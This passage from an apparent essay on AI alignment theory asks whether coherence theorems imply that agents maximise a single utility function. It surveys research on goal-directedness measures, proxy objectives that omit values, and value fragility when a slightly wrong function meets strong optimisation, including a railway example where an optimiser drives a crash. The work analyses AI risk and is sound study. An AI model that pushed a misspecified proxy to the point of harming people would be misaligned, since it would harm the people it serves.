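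Dreier agreed that fine distinctions between outcomes threaten to make the axioms trivial, and he saw why choices alone can't settle whether the man distinguishes outcomes this way. Nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the mountains, because what he refused depends on what was on offer. Dreier's remedy is to ask the man whether he had this distinction in mind. If he didn't, his preferences are intransitive.

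All three answers require knowing what matters, or what matters to the agent, before applying the axioms. Suppose the park authority closes the path one year and opens it the next, paying for new gates each time. It looks like Ngo's traveller, but the officials explain that birds and walkers ought to take turns. If taking turns is worth caring about, a closed path after an open year differs from a closed path after a closed year, and the authority is consistent. Before constructing a utility function, an observer who applies Broome's rule has to judge whether this is a good reason, and one who applies Dreier's has to ask the officials whether it is their reason.

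Wei Dai suggested a more neutral limit in reply to Ngo. Two possible trajectories would count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe, such as a person, a company or natural selection, is likely to distinguish between them. For example, nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so both patterns belong to the same outcome. A utility function over these outcomes therefore cannot rank the robot's actual pattern above all others.

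This restriction blocks Shah's construction for the robot, at least as a way of giving it a unique favourite. A function that ranks all outcomes equally still fits the robot, so the restriction also needs a rule against too much indifference. It blocks little else. Tourists pay for round trips all the time, so Ngo's traveller remains coherent. People also care about promises, fairness and taking turns, so Dai's outcomes have to distinguish trajectories that differ in these ways. The list of what some process might care about is empirical knowledge that doesn't come from the theorem. Ngo replied that if the argument relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, appealing to coherence adds little.

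### Does the description predict anything?

Another reply is that a fitted utility function always exists but may not be useful. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A longer program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one that leads to what the robot does, but its predictions would be no better. By contrast, predicting a chess program's moves by working through its code by hand would take far longer than asking what move one would make to win.

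Shah answered that this was close to his own account of goal-directedness and compatible with his argument. He doubted that it could show a system to be dangerous, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. This objection applies to Fernandez's looser suggestion that a system seems goal-directed to someone if modelling it that way is their best way of predicting it. The shortest-program version depends less on the observer, although it still depends on the programming language.

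Orseau, McGill and Legg had already turned a similar idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. A "device" chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The researchers gave each kind a prior probability of one half and updated on the moves. The table gives the negative natural log of the probability each explanation assigned to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

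| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.9 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle followed the walls, the comparison strongly favoured the device explanation, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid them. Unlike Shah's construction, these comparisons can favour either explanation.

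They can do so because Orseau and colleagues limited the possible goals to four balloons. If "run in circles" had been on the list, the agent explanation might have done as well as the device explanation on the first path. The fourth path is a warning for anyone who studies pluralists this way, because the triangle looked like a device when the researchers assumed one fixed goal, and like an agent only when they allowed for more than one.

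A preference for simple explanations might seem to remove the need for a list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it doesn't. They explain a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. At least three degenerate pairs fit any policy:

- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. This is close to Shah's construction.
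- A planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Any pair that generates the policy has to contain about as much information as the policy itself. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a pair that captures someone's real aims and biases to be more complex. They also argue that any such pair has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward function, under which the person is trying to do the reverse and failing.

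This is consistent with Fernandez, who compares programs that predict behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that predicts the park authority's choices picks the plan with the highest product of species and access. An observer can call that product the authority's reward. Or they can treat the whole program as a planner that follows a fixed procedure and has no goal, which adds perhaps one line. The program's length shows that the product is useful for prediction, but it doesn't determine which part of the program is the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about which goals are reasonable, and that no amount of observation will supply them.

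### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that compares predictions with chance. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and find the one that best predicts the mouse. The mouse's score is

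average of [log (probability the model gave to the mouse's move) − log (1 / number of possible moves)].

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by 2 changes nothing, as one would want from a vNM function. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since the measure tests only whether getting or missing the cheese could be an accident.)

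If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure searches all functions of some chosen variables for the one that fits best. If those variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any measure of this kind has to rule out this trivial result, either by leaving out the actions, as theirs can, or by penalising complicated functions.

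The utility function that best fits an agent's behaviour may not be the intended one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a region, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The agent headed for the nearest square, so a function that rewarded only the nearest squares explained its path better than the reward it was optimising. Similarly, an observer who saw a park authority meet its access target with the same boardwalk every time might conclude that it valued boardwalks for their own sake.

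*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer knows the agent's situation. (The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.) The paper describes an agent by an imagined environment, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a signal that marks success. A policy fits the description if it maximises the probability of at least one success. The paper proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some description, and that no random policy is uniquely optimal under any description. The proof for deterministic policies can use an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible, much like the correction to Shah's U.

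McGregor and colleagues point out that their theorem, unlike the classical ones, starts from behaviour alone, and that the descriptions that fit a single policy can differ by much more than a change of scale. They can say which descriptions are permissible but not yet which is better, and they suspect the answer will involve limits on an agent's memory and reasoning. They also call their result a kind of no-go theorem for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

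Two other papers draw more general conclusions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and they argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, return to the mouse and ask whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More generally, they ask how to tell an agent with one goal, such as winning a tennis match, from an agent whose goal includes one more condition, such as winning by a certain margin, which is again the problem of outcome individuation. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness isn't objective and measures only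 how well a formal model fits a system.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some descriptions predict far better than others. In the balloon experiments, the odds for some paths were overwhelming. But those odds depended on a list of goals, and the disagreement is about where that list comes from.

Researchers can also look for goal-directedness inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, noted that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small grids, and tried more complex environments. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations, using examples labelled by the kind of training each model received. The classifiers' results therefore depend on those labelled examples.

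Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural evidence with evidence from a model's internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. One utility function that fits this behaviour gives the key a small value of its own. Another gives it no value, and the model is merely confused about whether it needs the key. The moves fit both explanations, so Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's internal map of the grid. The map was coarse but roughly right about the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's actions broadly agreed with it. Such evidence can distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual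 desire, but it comes from the model's activations, not from a representation theorem.

### A rulebook written as a utility function

Suppose the park authority follows a rulebook instead of weighing species against access. It closes the path in a dry spring, opens it on public holidays unless cranes are nesting, and allows a school visit if it has promised one. Shah's construction turns the rulebook into a utility function that gives 1 for each decision the rulebook requires and 0 from the first departure onwards, so the authority maximises the function by following the rulebook.

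We have to look up the rule to find this function's value in a situation. If the officials add a rule about otters, the function changes because the rulebook did. If the rulebook doesn't cover a situation, the function is undefined there until somebody decides what to do. The officials can explain why the rule about cranes has priority over the one about holidays, and the function adds nothing to their explanation. According to Premise 4, once we have the function, the agent's several values explain nothing more about its choices. Here the values explain the choices and the function explains nothing more, because it is a copy of rules that the officials wrote with several values in mind.

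Multiplying each plan's species score by its access score gives a more informative function. It can rank any number of plans, and its ranking of the next plan could be wrong. But an observer can use it only after deciding to describe plans by species and access, the two things the officials said they cared about.

Compression could still favour the scalar claim in a particular case. Suppose an auditor finds that ticket revenue alone predicts all the authority's decisions, including those the officials justified as protecting the cranes, and predicts new decisions better than species and access do. That would be good evidence of a hidden objective. The auditor would have found this evidence by comparing rival descriptions of this authority, and could instead have found that revenue predicted nothing.

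## How agents with the same past choices differ under stronger optimisation

The fourth reading of the scalar claim is a prediction that the function that matches an agent's past choices will also match its choices in new situations. Stronger optimisation is a severe test of this prediction because an authority with more money, better technology or a faster way to search through plans can reach options far from any it has faced before, including some that are extreme on one value.

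### Two functions, one record

Suppose the marsh scores 10 for species and 10 for access, and for years the park authority has considered only small changes. It accepted a plan leading to (12, 9) and rejected one leading to (8, 11). Both decisions are consistent with maximising the sum of the scores, which is 20 today, 21 under the first plan and 19 under the second. They are also consistent with maximising the product, which is 100, 108 and 88. Then a donor offers to restore all the surrounding farmland on condition that nobody ever visits, which would lead to (100, 0). An authority that maximises the sum accepts, because the sum would rise from 20 to 100, while one that maximises the product refuses, because the product would fall from 100 to 0.

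If a plan changes the scores by a and b, the product becomes

(10 + a)(10 + b) = 100 + 10(a + b) + ab.

The term 10(a + b) is ten times the change in the sum, so the two authorities can disagree about leaving (10, 10) only when ab is at least as large in magnitude as that term. For (12, 9), ab is −2 and 10(a + b) is 10, so they agree. For the donor's offer, the terms are −900 and 800, so they disagree. Most smooth functions are similarly close to a weighted sum of the scores over small enough changes, even if they differ from it over larger ones.

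An observer could tell these two authorities apart without waiting for the donor. The plan (14, 7) has a higher sum than (10, 10) but a lower product, 98 rather than 100. An even gamble between (12, 12) and (8, 8) has the same expected sum as keeping (10, 10) but a higher expected product, 104 rather than 100.

With other functions, no such test exists. Imagine a third authority that wants enough of each value and no more. It maximises

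min(x, 12) + min(y, 12),

so points above 12 count for nothing. As long as neither score goes above 12, this authority agrees with the first one about every plan and every gamble. But the donor's offer is worth only 12 to it, and it refuses. No amount of evidence from the old range could have told an observer which of the two authorities they were watching.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that fitting a reward function to people's choices suits only narrow tasks and settings where people are willing to trade their values against each other. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If that is right, the officials may have had no attitude to a restored but deserted marsh until the donor proposed one. Someone who knew why the officials cared about walkers would then have a better chance of guessing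 their answer than someone who knew only the fitted function.

A defender of the scalar claim can fairly reply that each of the three authorities does have a function. Suppose the product represents the second authority's preferences over every plan and gamble, including those it has never met. If the authority keeps those preferences and acts on them, the product predicts that it will refuse the donor, and predicts all its later choices, however powerful it becomes. The vNM theorem is about that complete function. The donor's offer is therefore a problem for anyone who has fitted a function to a limited range of choices, but not for the first reading, on which a function merely describes the agent.

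### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Linear aggregation has a further weakness, which remains even if the observer may choose the weights after seeing the options. Suppose the plans are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). Their products are 10, 10 and 25, so the authority that maximises the product picks (5, 5). Now give species a weight of w and access a weight of 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The three plans score

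1 + 9w, 10 − 9w and 5.

The first two scores average 5.5 for any w, so at least one of them is above 5. An observer who insists on a weighted sum will therefore wrongly expect the authority to choose one of the lopsided plans. Letting the authority toss a coin between those plans, as the fungibility theorem allows, doesn't change its choice, because the expected product of the toss is still 10.

The sum log x + log y ranks plans whose outcomes are certain in the same order as this authority does, but it has no fixed rate of exchange between species points and access points.

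The difference can stay hidden while an authority is weak. Suppose a point of species costs 0.9, a point of access costs 1, and the budget of 19 exactly pays for 10 points of each. If the authority can move only a small part of its budget each year, it will first move money from access to species whether it maximises the sum or the product, because species are slightly cheaper. An observer could not tell from the first few years which one it maximises. The authority that maximises the product stops at about 10.6 points of species and 9.5 of access, when it is spending half its budget on each. The one that maximises the sum continues until it has about 21.1 points of species and no access, and the path is gone.

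### Leaving a value out

In these examples the fitted function contains both values, but an observer can also miss one altogether, perhaps because it never varied. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a capable optimiser is given a function that omits a value. A human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a "proxy" function that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources rule out having a lot of everything. The robot increases the proxy until it reaches the maximum or comes arbitrarily close to it.

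Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where overall utility is 16. It might then pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20, before finishing at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, and for the first half of the process optimising it seems to help the designer. In their plots, every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy eventually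 left the designer worse off than at the start.

The first of their two theorems is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more to raise one that the proxy includes. This needn't be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable.

The second theorem concerns unlimited losses. For any utility level u, a state is acceptable if it is feasible and gives the human at least u. Suppose that for every u the acceptable states form a closed and bounded set. Then some acceptable state has the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can raise its proxy further by taking a little more from a missing attribute, provided that attribute can fall that low. So the robot must leave the acceptable states to approach the proxy's maximum, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell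 also prove a converse. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its limit while the human's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Whether the condition holds depends partly on how the human's values combine. Suppose the marsh's scores are measured from today's level, (0, 0), and every point gained on one value means losing a point on the other. An authority that maximises x + y considers (−10, 10) and (−1,000, 1,000) as good as today, so its acceptable states have no bound and the condition fails. A robot that optimises only access does this authority no harm. A second authority has utility −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each point lost on a value lowers its utility twice as much as the one before. Its utility is −2 today and about −1,024 at (−10, 10). The theorem applies to this second authority, which, unlike the first, cares about keeping some of both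 values.

(The recommender example shows a loss but can't show an unlimited one, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the theorem's condition. Their constraint has to become tighter whenever an attribute rises. With squares, that is true only above zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so a robot that maximises revenue plus engagement stops at 14.1.)

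Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the human revise the proxy at regular intervals to fit the current situation. They find that, at least in theory, a human who does this gains from the robot even under adversarial assumptions about its behaviour. The park authority whose objective is the product could do this using weighted sums alone. At (10, 10), it tells the robot to weight species and access equally. At any other point (x, y), the right weights are y for species and x for access, because that is how much one more point of each adds to the product. At about (10.6, 9.5), the weights are 9.5 to 10.6, the same ratio as the costs, and the robot has no reason to move further. Each weighted sum is a good guide for a short distance, but none of them is the authority's objective.

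### One mistake and a strong search

A function can include every value and still be too simple, as when a sum is used in place of a product. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth made this criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which covers only functions that leave values out. Cross and colleagues study other ways a function can be slightly wrong. In their simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, humans score each state between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the AI's scores differ from the human scores on at most a certain share of states.

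Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The humans give a score of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 to turning only the second train, 0.4 to turning only the first, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The AI agrees with them about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1. If somebody tested the AI only on choices among the first three settings, including gambles over them, its choices would match the humans' exactly.

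To represent the strength of optimisation, Cross and colleagues use a number k. In one version, which they call a Boltzmann optimiser, the AI makes each state's probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(k × score). If the four settings start out equally likely, the results are:

| k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
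| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The mistake hardly matters at k = 1 but determines nearly the whole outcome at k = 50, even though the AI's scores are the same in every row.

Cross and colleagues prove that if the humans consider no state perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic function of this kind can get through training whenever the guarantee allows even one mistake. The function only has to give the worst state a score of 1. With two switches, that mistake affects a quarter of the states, but with twenty switches there are over a million states, so even a guarantee that permits one error in a million allows it. Humans who consider many states perfect are better protected, because a catastrophic function then has to undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue the worst one. When the states vary continuously and the guarantee ignores small differences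 in score, catastrophic functions exist however strict the guarantee is.

These results show that such functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Not every mistake of this sort is dangerous, either. Rohin Shah gives the example of a function that approves some histories and rejects the rest, and mistakenly approves one in which he stubs his toe. An AI could fully maximise that function without harming anyone much. The crash, by contrast, is so bad for the humans because the AI ranks the worst state above every good one.

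An agent's chance of choosing a plan it overrates depends on how it searches. Suppose a clerk's scoring formula overrates one plan in a thousand, and scores each of these above every sound plan. If the clerk scores ten plans and adopts the best, the chance of adopting an overrated one is about 1%. If a computer scores ten thousand plans for the clerk, the chance is nearly 100%. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top share of its options instead of taking the best. If it picks from the top tenth, about one pick in a hundred will be an overrated plan, however many plans it considers.

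The clerk with the computer and the quantilizer may use the same formula. An observer who knew the formula, including its mistakes, would still need to know how the agent uses it. So the fourth reading requires both a function that is right about options the agent has never faced and an agent that maximises that function.

### Whether pressure makes agents scalar

A defender of the scalar claim might reply that even if today's pluralists aren't scalar agents, strong optimisation would make them so, since an agent that keeps wasting what it wants has reason to stop. Grace argues for a pressure of this kind towards coherence and describes three routes. An agent may reform its own preferences, whoever builds or selects the agent may reform them, or coherent agents may outcompete the others.

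Grace's example is an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings. Shah's construction gives a utility function that rewards exactly these purchases. Grace replies that the program may want its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and may weigh these differently at different moments. If so, it has a reason to change, even though an outsider could describe its behaviour as consistent. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk, while in the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably resolve their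 quarrel and drive off.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She points out that people still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The summary by AI Impacts finds some pressure towards coherence in systems that start with a minimal level of goal-directedness, but no proof that advanced AI must be coherent. In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah largely agreed that the argument may explain how a system with weak goals, meaning it is sometimes drawn to certain outcomes, could come to pursue them consistently, but not how a system with no goals could acquire weak ones.

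Even an agent with goals may not see why it should reform. Suppose someone pays a little for each of several pizza swaps and ends up with their original pizza and less money. By their own preferences, each swap was an improvement worth its price. It isn't obvious why they should count the lost money but ignore the improvements. In a footnote, Grace allows that an incoherent creature might have no reason to reform by its own standards, though she suspects that in practice such creatures often want to.

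In reply to Shah, Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the agent seeing anything. He argued that almost any training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalise circular strategies. Evolution does much the same with animals, which is why they mostly behave as if their desires were ranked. He expects training to eliminate even an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, though an AI with such a preference is conceivable.

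Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this argument has two parts: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent which cares about outcomes will behave as Yudkowsky describes. Coherence supports only the second. An agent might instead want to avoid planning and act at random, and it could satisfy that desire very competently. Byrnes still expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He thinks there are good arguments for the first part, one being that companies already train AI systems on whether they achieve results, but he objects that Yudkowsky tends to assume it without arguing for it. In *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard*, he traces Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximiser to this assumption. A commenter there objected that Yudkowsky never says all of an AI's preferences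 will be about future outcomes, and might accept that some won't be.

Byrnes also described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market who don't care about finishing with play money and all want the prices to match their favourite silly numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits available everywhere. Another participant replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded coherently. This can happen, but only if at least one player wants the money.

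Other pressures may push towards preferences that aren't about outcomes. Many people, for example, won't lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out. One contributor to the debate expects agents that deal with each other regularly to face strong pressure to have such preferences and to make them visible. Developers can also choose what kind of preferences to aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires coherence across everything an agent might do, and suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but fit no overall utility function.

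The argument over outcomes matters less for the scalar claim than for AI risk, though, because an agent that cares only about outcomes can still care about two things in them, such as surviving species and visitors on the path. The authority that maximises the product never trades in circles, so training that penalised circular trades would not change it. If the training scored plans by the product, Ruth, who calculates it, and Tom, who compares factors, would get the same marks whenever they calculated accurately. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect a well-trained agent to rank its options, but the pluralist and the monist don't disagree about whether an agent can have a single ranking.

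Ngo's objection to Grace is about what we can learn from the ranking. He compares expected utility to the "health points" of a computer game, where a character dies on reaching zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person's health is a quantity of points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should rank emergency patients by such points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would be a bad guide for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism. Similarly, a utility function might be all an observer needs to predict a coherent agent's choices, and still be a poor guide to the concepts and desires that produce them.

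### What an agent gives up by becoming coherent

If a pluralist yields to strong pressure, Grace's example suggests that it would keep its existing values and gain an exact exchange rate between them. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She expects reform to leave it valuing a red ball at, say, exactly twelve blue ones, and thinks it much less likely to end up wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin.

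The officials who couldn't settle on a rate for trading species against access would change in the same way if they fixed it at one to one. A single utility function would then represent their preferences, which previously required a set of functions. But they could just as reasonably have chosen another rate, so the new function can't be what they had been pursuing before.

Reform can also remove a value. Grace mentions two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They would get further in some direction if either of them drove the whole way, but they would also get further if they agreed to visit the mountain today and the sea tomorrow. Both solutions are coherent, and the pressure towards coherence doesn't favour the first. Which one an agent reaches depends on what it wanted at the start and on how it detects and resolves its conflicts, as Grace says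 of reform in general.

Competition might do more damage. A park authority that spends money on cranes will grow more slowly than one that puts all its ticket revenue into more car parks, and in a harsh enough contest only the second may survive. The same contest would also eliminate an authority that cared only about cranes, even though it has only one value. Competition here selects for an interest in revenue and would work against any other aim, whether an agent had one or several.

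One commenter on Grace's essay saw some evidence in evolution, which has produced intelligent animals that pursue several goals at once and accept less than the maximum of each. Obsession and addiction occur, but they haven't become dominant. The commenter added that we may not have been around long enough to see the eventual outcome.

An agent that has fixed its exchange rates can also look more single-minded than it is. If Grace's creature, after its reform, had access to a large market where a red ball cost eleven blue ones, it would trade all its blue balls for red. It would seem to an observer to want only red balls, and this would be more striking the richer the creature was. If the price then rose to thirteen, the creature would sell all its red balls for blue.
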